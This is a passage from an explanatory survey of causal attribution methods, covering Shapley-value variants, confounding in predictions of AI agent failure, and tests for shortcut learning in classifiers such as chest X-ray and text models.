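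Learning a graph works only under certain conditions. Martin and Haufe used the DirectLiNGAM algorithm on 3,000 simulated linear systems, and it recovered the graphs well enough for their method to remove collider bias. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) tested the same algorithm more widely. The correlation between the algorithm's estimated effects and the true ones was 1.00 in small linear systems with non-Gaussian noise, but only 0.31 when small neural networks generated the data.

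FADO is a pretrained neural network that estimates effects directly from a table, without producing a graph or a Shapley value. To train it, Flaxman and colleagues generated tables from 11 kinds of random causal model. For each feature, they calculated how much the average outcome changes if somebody moves the feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. The network learned to predict these changes from the table alone. For a new table, it approximates the average effect across the causal models that could have produced the table, weighted by how common each model was in training and how well it fits the data.

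On new simulated data, FADO's estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.79 to 0.98, depending on the setting, compared with 0.34 to 0.64 for SHAP. FADO also did better than do-Shapley values on three of five kinds of data, even though the do-Shapley calculation used the true causal model. This is partly because the test measured the effect of changing one feature, whereas a do-Shapley value divides a joint effect among features.

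FADO did worse where the data do not determine the causes. In simulations with hidden confounders, it estimated average effects of 0.34 to 0.81 standard deviations of the outcome for features that only reflected a confounder and had no true effect. In the subscription data, "bugs reported" is a feature of this kind. Flaxman and colleagues also added a noisy copy of the outcome to data from a real email campaign. FADO estimated a large effect for the copy and almost none for the email, which the company had assigned at random. The researchers recommend FADO for ranking features, not for estimating the size of an effect.

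### An impossibility theorem

All these methods need causal assumptions, either from an expert or from the simulations used in training. Lee and colleagues prove that explanations of single events always require such assumptions.

Their *counterfactual Shapley value* is based on what would have happened in a particular case, given everything observed about it. In one example, 90% of people get the flu only if they skip the flu shot, 9% never get it, and 1% get it either way. 10% of people get the shot. Alice got the shot and still caught the flu. The shot lowers the risk from the population average of 82% to 1%, so its do-Shapley value is −81 points. But Alice must be among the 1% who get the flu either way, so the shot made no difference in her case, and its counterfactual Shapley value is zero.

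The theorem assumes that all variables are binary, that every combination of values occurs, and that we know the exact probability of each combination but nothing about the causes. For any feature, one causal model that fits these probabilities perfectly gives the feature the highest possible counterfactual Shapley value, and another that fits equally well gives it the lowest. In the factory, every visited machine that failed might have survived without its visit, or all of them might have failed anyway. The same records fit both possibilities, and more records would not help tell them apart.

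Flaxman and colleagues cite a revised version of the report from May 2026. They summarise its theorem more broadly, as showing that without causal assumptions, no method, including SHAP and LIME, can meet all of the report's requirements for an explanation. The requirements are that features that could not have affected the outcome get zero credit, real causes get some credit, and unusual causes get more credit than usual ones.

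Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, also want to explain single events. They imagine a bank that rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. A woman with bad credit applies and is refused. SHAP tends to divide the responsibility about equally between her gender and her credit, even though the bank never checked her credit. They consider causal Shapley values an improvement but find that these values can also conflict with the causal structure. Their own method gives gender more responsibility than credit, but it requires a complete causal model that can simulate what would have happened under different conditions.

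### Effects or shares of credit

A user who knows the graph well enough to calculate these values could instead estimate the effects directly. A visit lowers the risk of a heavily loaded machine by 10 points, and the average reduction over all machines is 7.5 points. Either number is more useful to a maintenance manager than a causal Shapley value of −2.5.

Defenders reply that measuring each cause's effect separately does not show how to divide responsibility among several causes. Lee and colleagues give the example of grass that is wet because it rained and the sprinkler was on. Removing either one would leave the grass wet, so each has an effect of zero given the other, but together they account for all of the wetness. Shapley values that compare this case with no rain and no sprinkler give each cause half the credit.

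Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, apply this idea to actions that somebody could take. The user of their Causal Attribution Score declares a list of actions, each with a baseline and a target. The score divides the joint effect of all the actions on the real outcome. Suppose a heavily loaded machine without a visit has a 40% risk of failure, and the manager could order a visit, reduce the load or do both. The risk would be 30% with only the visit, 10% with only the lighter load and 5% with both, if the classifier's risks are causal. The Shapley values are

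$$\phi_{\text{visit}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(30 - 40) + (5 - 10)\bigr] = -7.5$$

$$\phi_{\text{lighter load}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(10 - 40) + (5 - 30)\bigr] = -27.5$$

The Shapley values add up to the joint effect of −35 points, whereas the separate effects of −10 and −30 add up to −40. The score converts them into shares, 21% for the visit and 79% for the lighter load. If the actions did not interact, the shares would be proportional to the separate effects, and the calculation over different orders would be unnecessary.

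Georgiades and Varnava tested this on simulated data with three actions. Their estimated shares were off by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.173 for shares based on separate effects. The advantage disappeared when the actions did not interact and grew when they interacted strongly. However, they counted the true Shapley shares as the correct ones, so the test measures how well the method estimates Shapley shares and leaves open whether those shares are the right division.

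The objection seems right for choosing an action. The manager needs to know the risk under each option and what the option costs, and a share of 21% gives neither. Georgiades and Varnava themselves say that the score is not a quantity to optimise and that choosing an action requires the raw effects. The reply is stronger when the joint effect has already happened and somebody has to divide the credit between, for example, two teams that each carried out one of the actions, though even then the Shapley formula is a convention for dividing it.

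### Shares of confounding bias

Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, divide up an error instead of an effect. They start with one treatment and ask how much each recorded feature contributes to the confounding. The value function is the bias that remains after adjusting for only the features in S, with a minus sign:

$$v(S) = -\bigl(\text{apparent effect after adjusting for } S - \text{true effect}\bigr)$$

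In the factory, the bias without adjustment is 16.5 points. Adjusting for the operators' rough record of load reduces it to 7.7, and adjusting for the exact load removes it. If the data contain both features, the exact load gets ½ × (16.5 + 7.7) = 12.1 points of the bias and the rough record gets ½ × (16.5 − 7.7) = 4.4.

The operators' record gets a share although it affects neither visits nor failures. The shares therefore show which features help remove the bias, not which ones create it. They could still help an analyst decide what to measure in the next study. SHAP values for a model of the treatment effect would not show this, because they show which features make the effect larger or smaller. A confounder that raises the risk equally with and without treatment can get a SHAP value of zero in such a model.

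The "true effect" in the formula is the estimate after adjusting for all recorded features, so Brockschmidt and colleagues must assume that these include every confounder. If worn-out machines got fewer visits and nobody recorded wear, the shares would still add up to the total, but the total would omit the bias from wear.

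## Why AI agents fail: the effect of task difficulty

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling a tool, such as a code editor, reading the result and choosing what to do next. Failed runs waste computation, so researchers train a separate model, the classifier, to predict from an unfinished run whether it will fail. Agents are convenient for studying common causes because, unlike a pump or a patient, an agent can attempt exactly the same task many times.

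Almost all the evidence concerns classifiers and statistical associations, not Shapley values, but it is relevant to attributions because they describe a classifier. If long runs predict failure because hard tasks take longer, the length of a long run will get a high attribution for the same reason. The agents in these studies are older than the leading ones of December 2026, so the failure rates are out of date, but this reasoning does not depend on those rates.

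One exception is *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which did compute SHAP values. An agent attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks once each, and a second language model checked every run and flagged any of six kinds of mistake. A logistic regression then predicted success from the flags. Incorrect tool use had the third-largest average attribution, close behind the second. Yet runs with this flag succeeded more often than runs without it, 70% against 57%. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the flagged runs may have attempted more complex tool use. The flag may also have been more common on easier tasks, or the gap may be due to chance, which is quite possible with 50 runs. With one run per task, the data cannot separate a property of the run from a property of the task. The researchers call the attributions correlative and say that these attributions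 do not explain why a specific run failed.

### Longer runs and harder tasks

Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared successful and failed runs of three coding agents on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. An agent succeeds if its change to the code passes the project's tests. Failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average, depending on the agent and the part of the collection. Where the gap was largest, successful runs took 54 steps and failed runs took 99. Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that stopping runs early could save computation on "doomed attempts".

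A run may be long because something went wrong or just because the task is hard. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, tested this on 9,374 runs by 19 agents, nearly all of which attempted the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. They then compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. In this comparison, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6.

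The first comparison, between runs of the same agent, does not control for task difficulty. All 19 agents took more steps on tasks that fewer agents could solve, so difficulty confounds the relationship between length and failure. The second comparison, between agents on the same task, does not control for ability. If better agents also work for longer, for example because they run more tests, their successes will be longer than weaker agents' failures.

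An invented example shows that both patterns can appear even if length has no effect. Two agents attempt two tasks 100 times each, and the number of steps depends only on the agent and the task.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 20 steps, 60% succeed | 40 steps, 10% succeed |
| Stronger agent | 30 steps, 90% succeed | 60 steps, 50% succeed |

For both agents, failed runs are longer on average than successful ones: 34 steps against 23 for the weaker agent, and 55 against 41 for the stronger. But within each task, successful runs are longer on average than failed ones: 26 steps against 22 on the easy task, and 57 against 47 on the hard one.

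Suppose we train a classifier to predict failure from run length alone. If we train it only on the weaker agent's runs, it gives a 40-step run a 90% probability of failure and a 20-step run 40%, so the Shapley value of length is +25 points for the 40-step run. If we train it only on runs of the easy task, it gives a 30-step run 10% and a 20-step run 40%, so the Shapley value is −15 points for the 30-step run. Both values describe their classifiers correctly, but neither would help someone decide whether to limit the number of steps.

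Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that length is an ambiguous signal and recommend looking at how an agent works instead. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents, so they propose a monitor that flags early editing. This evidence has the same weakness as their second comparison, because a stronger language model may both read more code first and write better fixes. In one agent framework, swapping the language model changed the success rate by up to 51.5 percentage points. Each agent's habits also varied little from task to task, so a monitor for early editing might mostly detect which agent is running. The correlation doesn't show whether making a weak agent read first would help it solve more tasks.

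### The same agent on the same task

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) holds both the agent and the task fixed by using data in which an agent attempts the same task several times. It again uses AUROC, here the probability that a random failed run gets a higher failure score than a random successful one. Ties count half, so giving every run the same score yields 0.5, the same as random guessing. *Pooled* AUROC draws the two runs from the whole dataset, while *within-task* AUROC draws both from the same agent's attempts at the same task.

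One example uses two bug reports from Django, a web framework. The same agent attempted each one ten times, solving django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. Suppose a score ignores the run and just gives each task's failure rate, 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful runs gives 100 pairs to compare.

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Which run scores higher |
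|---|---|---|---|
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 9 × 9 = 81 | The failed one |
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 1 × 1 = 1 | The successful one |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 18/2)/100 = 0.90, which looks excellent for a failure predictor. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50.

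In this example, 18% of the pairs come from the same task. That share shrinks as the number of tasks grows. It is 0.07% in one of the datasets, which has 500 tasks and ten attempts at each. Raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 in that dataset would add 0.0003 to the pooled AUROC if the other comparisons stayed the same. Pooled AUROC therefore barely measures how well a classifier separates successful runs from failed runs of the same task.

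The largest dataset contains about 80,000 runs of a coding agent that used three versions of the language model Llama 3. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained classifiers on the first few turns of each run and compared the classifiers with a score based only on how often the same model failed the task.

| Basis of the score | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
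| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The score computed without data from the run performs far better than the others on the pooled measure. It reaches 0.945, slightly above the range of 0.85 to 0.94 that other researchers have reported for monitors that use that data.

Monitors by other researchers did no better early in a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined several early monitors and found within-task AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.55. One of them, EarlyEval, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything. In the dataset with 500 tasks, the length of the run so far had a within-task AUROC of only 0.502 to 0.503 at the first, third, fifth and tenth turns. Training a classifier to rank attempts at the same task helped only slightly, so training on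 pooled data does not fully explain the weak results.

Some published tests also made monitors look better by checking them after a fixed fraction of the run, such as 25%. Finding that point requires knowing the run's final length, so the checkpoint's position reveals that length. For one monitor, checking this way raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.63.

Any early signal is weak. The study of the model's internal activations was precise enough to rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but not one of 0.53. The signal grows as the run proceeds. It was also stronger for weaker models. Across 17 models in another dataset, within-task AUROC reached 0.83 for the weakest and was below 0.50 for the two strongest. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat this as an association because the models differ in more than ability. If this pattern holds for newer agents, their failures will be harder to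 predict from the run.

Studies of language models answering mathematics problems can also confuse differences between problems with differences between attempts. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) examined claims that a model's internal activations reveal within a few words whether its answer will be correct. A reconstruction of one such predictor had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens (words or parts of words), but 0.496, about chance, among attempts at the same problem. Bulut also points out that many studies use only one attempt per problem. Every comparison between a correct and an incorrect attempt is then between different problems, so even a very high AUROC could be due entirely to difficulty.

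Knowing a task's difficulty still helps in deciding whether to attempt it. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed computation budget. With the smallest budget for one model, a policy that chose tasks by another model's success rates solved 162, while a policy that took the tasks in turn solved 53. In a similar test with a second model, adding a monitor that stopped unpromising runs did not help. The monitor would have needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 to make stopping runs worthwhile for that model.

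A restart gives the agent the same task, so it helps only when the failure came from the particular run. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) links restart policies to comparisons within the same task in four coding-agent settings.

### Acting on an accurate prediction

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of acting on failure predictions. A small language model, trained to predict failure at each step of a run, reached an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks outside its training data. Whenever the predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, the system either added a warning or undid the agent's last action and let it try again.

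On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time without interventions and at most 38.5% with them. On GAIA, a set of harder assistant tasks, its success rate fell from 47% to at most 17%. Two other agents' success rates fell less, but none of the interventions improved any agent's success rate on either set. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores where the agents usually failed, the largest gain was 2.8 points.

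The result depends on three rates. Let p be the agent's failure rate without interventions, r the share of failing runs that the interventions rescue, and d the share of successful runs that they ruin. Then

$$\text{change in success rate} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

In a pilot on ALFWorld, p was about 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%. The formula gives 0.89 × 12 − 0.11 × 56, a gain of 4.5 points. With the same r and d, an agent that fails only half the time (p = 50%) would lose 22 points.

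More accurate failure predictions would have limited benefit. One agent on HotPotQA succeeded in 57% of runs when left alone, 51% when a trained predictor decided when to intervene, and 49% when interventions came at random moments about as often. Even intervening only in runs that would otherwise have failed would have raised success to just 65%. Whether to intervene depends on how the agent responds to being interrupted, as well as how likely it is to fail if left alone.

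The AUROC of 0.94 also pools steps from runs on 21 test tasks, so some of it may reflect task difficulty. But the test with random interventions suggests that the interruptions themselves caused most of the damage.

### Does leaving the usual path cause failure?

Lee (2026) argues in *Capable but Unreliable* that agents often fail because they drift away from the usual way of solving a task. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 language models each attempted 108 tasks three times. In 515 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

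Lee defines the usual path as the set of tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs on a task, leaving out runs by related models. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with this set divided by the number of distinct tools in the two combined. If the usual path has three tools and a run uses those three plus one other, its adherence is 3/4. In the 488 combinations of model and task with enough data, successful runs had an average adherence 0.06 higher than failed runs in the same combination.

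This comparison removes the effects of both task difficulty and the model's ability, which neither of Mehtiyev and Assunção's comparisons of run lengths did. Lee argues that the runs differ only because of random sampling, so the difference in adherence can be interpreted causally. But random sampling affects everything the agent does in a run, not just its choice of tools. Suppose an agent misreads a date in a spreadsheet. The wrong date could spoil the result and also lead the agent to try unusual tools when the figures don't add up. Forcing the agent back to the usual tools would not correct the date. Lee acknowledges that the design cannot rule out an unobserved variable that affects both adherence and success.

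Successful and failed runs showed no clear difference in adherence during the first half, and the gap was largest at the end. Lee interprets this as gradual drift, supported by the finding that one unusual tool call makes the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual. But a problem that begins midway and persists would produce the same patterns, so the timing does not show which explanation is correct.

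Adherence can also partly reflect the outcome. In Lee's example, the usual path includes writing a file. The successful and failed runs were identical for five steps, then the failed run called a different tool, made 32 more unusual calls and ended without writing the file. Its adherence was low partly because it never finished the job, so low adherence can't fully explain why it failed.

The design therefore provides useful evidence that drift is associated with failure within the same model and task, but it doesn't show that drift causes failure. Lee also estimates, without having restarted any runs, that restarting the third with the lowest adherence would raise their success rate by 8.8 points. This assumes that the new runs would match the adherence of successful ones and that their success would rise accordingly. Lee proposes an experiment that would steer some copies of a run back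 to the usual tools and leave others alone.

### Replaying a failed run

Researchers have begun to run such tests on individual steps. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, examined the common practice of asking a person or a language model to mark the first mistake in a failed run. They restarted the agent from successive points in the run and estimated its chance of success from each. At 66% of the marked steps, the chance of success did not drop. The newest language models they used as judges also marked mistakes in 18 of 20 successful runs.

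*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) changes one step of an agent's run, lets the agent continue from there and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. It can also divide credit among several steps with Shapley values. These Shapley values, like do-Shapley values, describe effects on the real outcome, whereas the SHAP values for the airline tasks described a classifier.

In a few cases, a replay can show exactly why a run failed. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Coherence Collapse* that the more capable models usually edited the right functions even when they failed. In five failed runs, the agent had produced a fix identical to the reference solution and later overwritten it. Kim and colleagues submitted the earlier versions, and all five passed the tests. This showed that the runs would have succeeded without the later edits, whereas nobody can answer the equivalent question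 for the broken pump.

The researchers could identify the five fixes only because they had the reference solutions, which an agent doesn't have while working on a task. A version of the idea that relied on agreement between parallel attempts raised GPT-5's success rate by 3.0 percentage points on 500 tasks, but this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

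## Finding what makes a classifier err

When a classifier predicts a breakdown but the pump keeps running for months, an engineer may want to know why the classifier was wrong. This is also a causal question, but it is about a program, and programs are easy to experiment on. The engineer can change an input and run the classifier again, alter the internal activity of a neural network, or change the training data and train a new classifier.

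Marginal Shapley values describe the effect of changing a program's inputs, but they don't depend on whether the prediction was correct, so they can't explain an error by themselves.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Many errors come from *shortcut learning*, in which a classifier relies on a signal that accompanies the outcome in the training data but not where people will use the classifier. Ordinary tests tend to miss it because developers usually test on a held-back part of their own data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that this part often contains the same spurious associations, so accuracy stays high.

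In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai, 34% of X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A network trained on both had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system in Indiana.

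Much of the network's pooled AUROC of 0.931 came from recognising the hospital. Scoring each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the image, gives 0.861, much as task difficulty alone predicted the failures of AI agents. When Zech and colleagues tested the same network within a single hospital system, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The network therefore did no worse in Indiana than at the hospitals it was trained on. The pooled test had overstated how well it could distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without.

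A second network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heatmaps of the regions that influenced this network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. Covering the tokens would not have been enough to hide the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each sufficient to identify it with at least 95% certainty. The heatmaps explained the network that named hospitals, so they showed what information was available to the pneumonia network, but not what it used.

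The best evidence that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue comes from an experiment on the training data. Zech and colleagues drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only the share of pneumonia cases from each system.

| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUROC at the same hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
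| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more informative the hospital was, the better the network did in the internal test, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. It is less certain whether the imbalance made the network worse there, because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and each figure could be off by about 0.09.

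Early COVID-19 classifiers could use an even stronger shortcut. Their developers had taken all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way and found that the networks lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals. Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the markers that distinguish left from right, arrows drawn on the images, and the image edges.

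### Signals that nobody suspects

Zech and colleagues had described such markers two years earlier, so anyone looking at the COVID-19 maps had reason to suspect them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations help a user who has no such suspicion.

The researchers planted signals in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The signals were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to the hand X-rays of all children before puberty, then trained a network to estimate the stage of bone growth. To test whether a network relied on a signal, they added the signal to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class that the signal marked. They classed a network as flawed if this happened more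 than 85% of the time, and as sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

Four attribution methods, including integrated gradients, highlighted the tag when the image contained it and the network was flawed. They also tended to give false alarms, highlighting the tag when the network was sound and ignored it. For the blurred background, none was reliable, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

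On images without the tag, a flawed network's maps could not show the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with those of a sound network and concluded that they would not alert a user to the flaw. By the paper's own scale, most of the maps were only weakly similar to the sound network's, so the maps did differ. But a user with one suspect classifier has no sound one for comparison, and a difference between two maps doesn't identify the signal. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for unknown signals, but it also evaluates them by comparing flawed and sound networks.

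Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants got a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

| What participants saw | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, warning |
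|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the flawed classifier. Attribution maps may have raised some doubts, since they lowered its median rating from 4 to 3 while the sound classifier's stayed at 4. Only participants who were both warned and shown the importance of named concepts rated the flawed classifier below the midpoint. Somebody has to choose those concepts in advance, which requires already having an idea of what might be wrong.

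The study covers only images, and none of its methods used Shapley values. A table of factory records is an easier case in one respect, because every column already has a name and appears in the chart, whereas somebody has to think of a name for an image feature such as a blurred background.

More recent work still mostly tests signals that the researchers chose. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added the same patch to training images and to test images of ships. As the patch became more common in training, more of the attribution fell on it. This confirms what Adebayo and colleagues found for visible signals, that attributions can locate a learned shortcut in an image that contains it.

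Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, try to name possible shortcuts. They cut out the parts of a recording that explain a classifier's decisions, have audio-capable language models describe each part, and use another language model to extract the recurring concepts. If many explanations for "dog barking" contained traffic noise, a person could see that in a list without having thought of traffic beforehand. The person would still have to decide whether the concept is a legitimate clue or a shortcut.

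### A rule inferred from phishing emails

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues, January 2026) shows how SHAP is used in practice to diagnose errors. The researchers trained three language models to label emails as spam or legitimate. The best one, a version of Google's Gemma 2, labelled 91% of the test emails correctly after training on a mixture of three datasets. The researchers then computed SHAP values for the words in some of the emails that it got wrong.

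One misclassified email was a newsletter from a computer security website, which the dataset labels as spam but the model classified as legitimate. "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the output towards legitimate, and "FREE" and "SPONSOR" pushed it less strongly towards spam. From cases like this, Bobe and colleagues inferred that the model classifies emails as legitimate when their style is formal and professional. They call this rule the direct cause of the model's main type of error and trace the rule to corporate emails from the energy company Enron, one of the three datasets.

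The attributions support only the statement about those words in that email. "Security" and "Industry News" reflect topic as much as style, and the model might also have reacted to the newsletter layout. Style is a property of the whole email, and SHAP values for single words can't separate it from vocabulary. The link to Enron is a further claim about the training data, and it fits poorly with the fact that this model was trained on the most varied mixture.

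The email may be mislabeled rather than misclassified. When Bobe and colleagues used the same model to check the labeling, its confident predictions contradicted 17% of the labels in the Enron data and 22% of those in a collection of recent phishing emails. They warn that people have not yet confirmed that these labels are wrong. Still, a newsletter about computer security could be legitimate mail with a wrong label, and then the attributions would explain a correct prediction.

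Editing the emails would test the rule. Take spam emails that the model accepted and write three new versions of each:

- a casual version that keeps words such as "Security" and "Industry News";
- a formal version with neutral words in their place;
- a casual version with neutral words.

The sender, the links and the request stay the same. If the rule is right, the casual versions should get a higher spam probability even when they keep the original key words, and replacing only those words should make little difference. If vocabulary is responsible, the reverse should happen. Any rewriting might affect the output, so the test should also include a version with new sentences but the same style and key words. Someone who doesn't know the hypothesis should confirm that every version is still spam. If the rule is right, the model should also miss casual spam it previously caught when that spam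 is rewritten in formal prose.

Bobe and colleagues created pairs of emails that differed in one respect, such as a generic greeting or a suspicious link. They used these pairs to examine how the pattern of attention changed in attention heads, the components of a language model that relate words to one another. A change in the pattern shows that a head responds to the greeting, for example. To find out whether the head also affects the label, they would have to disable it and run the model again.

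### Changing the input

DeGrave and colleagues ran this kind of test on their COVID-19 networks by swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect, so the markers themselves, not just the disturbance to the image, caused the change.

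*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the procedure for text. In one of its tasks, a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, "never" is much more common in contradictions. A language model proposes such patterns as small programs that can check any sentence, and statistical tests discard those with no reliable association with a label. Another language model then rewrites sentences to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was using the pattern.

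The classifier BERT used nine of ten patterns and the similar classifier RoBERTa used six, although both had learned from the same data. In a separate test on the sentiment of film reviews, the procedure found associations in the data but no pattern that the classifiers used. A spurious association in the training data is therefore a reason to test a classifier, but it does not show that the classifier has learned the association.

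It is hard to make an edit that changes only one thing. When a sentence contained several suspicious patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava by default removed them together, so some of the effect credited to one pattern may come from another. An edit can also have no effect because the same information remains elsewhere in the input. For example, a network could still recognise the hospital from the rest of an NIH X-ray with the metal token removed.

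An edit that changes the output shows that the classifier uses a signal, but it may also use that signal when it is right. To explain errors, the edit has to correct a good share of the wrong predictions without making as many correct predictions wrong.

### Changing the training data

Retraining can show where a shortcut came from. When Zech and colleagues retrained with the same pneumonia rate for both hospital systems, the performance gap between the internal test and Indiana nearly disappeared. But balancing removes only the associations that researchers think to balance. Within Mount Sinai, another network could always distinguish X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours, which the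 researchers noticed only when they inspected the images themselves.

A more drastic test is to delete a feature and retrain the classifier. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to XGBoost classifiers that predict whether a student will answer the next exercise correctly. The larger of two datasets contains about 2.6 million answers, and the classifier uses 13 features, such as the exercise's difficulty and the student's earlier accuracy.

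| Features removed | AUROC without the top SHAP features | AUROC without random features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.777 | 0.777 |
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.750 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.688 |

The features with high SHAP values carried useful information. Two simpler rankings, one of them permutation importance, did about as well in the same test, so the result is not specific to Shapley values.

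The weakness of this test is that retraining produces a different classifier. Padi and colleagues warn that it can switch to redundant features and recover part of the lost performance. For instance, a student's accuracy over the last ten answers is closely related to the student's overall accuracy. Or suppose a pump has two vibration sensors on the same bearing and the original classifier uses only the first. Deleting that sensor and retraining would barely reduce performance, although every prediction of the original classifier depended on it. A large drop therefore means that the other features could not replace the deleted information, but a small drop doesn't show whether the original classifier used the feature.

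Removal tests are good at exposing mistakes in the data. Padi and colleagues had at first measured the difficulty of a skill as the share of correct answers among all the *other* training answers on that skill. With K correct answers out of N, and y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, an answer's difficulty value is

$$\frac{K - y}{N - 1}$$

If 70 of 100 answers are correct, leaving each answer out of its own average gives correct answers a value of 69/99 = 69.7% and wrong ones 70/99 = 70.7%. The trees learned to infer the label from this tiny difference, which does not exist for new students. The feature accounted for about 36% of the total attribution, and AUROC on new students fell from about 0.77 to 0.63. The removal test failed until the calculation was corrected.

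In the other dataset, an exercise that involved several skills appeared as several rows with the same result, so accuracy over the last ten answers could include the answer the classifier was supposed to predict. That feature had the highest average SHAP value of the 13. After Padi and colleagues removed the duplicates, it fell to fifth place, and they withdrew a conclusion about how the two datasets differ. The first ranking had described its classifier correctly, but it didn't show that the classifier was exploiting duplicate rows.

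### Separating the signal from the label

The last kind of test looks for cases where the signal and the label disagree, without changing the classifier or its inputs. Ravuru and Srivastava use it as a low-effort first screen. They take sentence pairs that contain "never" but are not contradictions, and check whether the classifier labels them as contradictions more often than it does comparable pairs without the word. Because sentences with "never" may also differ in other ways, they treat a positive result as provisional and follow it up by editing the sentences.

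Entire test sets can serve the same purpose. HANS, for example, contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words, but the second often doesn't follow from the first. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the last layer of their classifiers on data in which the confirmed patterns no longer predicted the label. Accuracy on HANS rose by up to 12.6 percentage points, which is good evidence that the patterns had been causing errors there.

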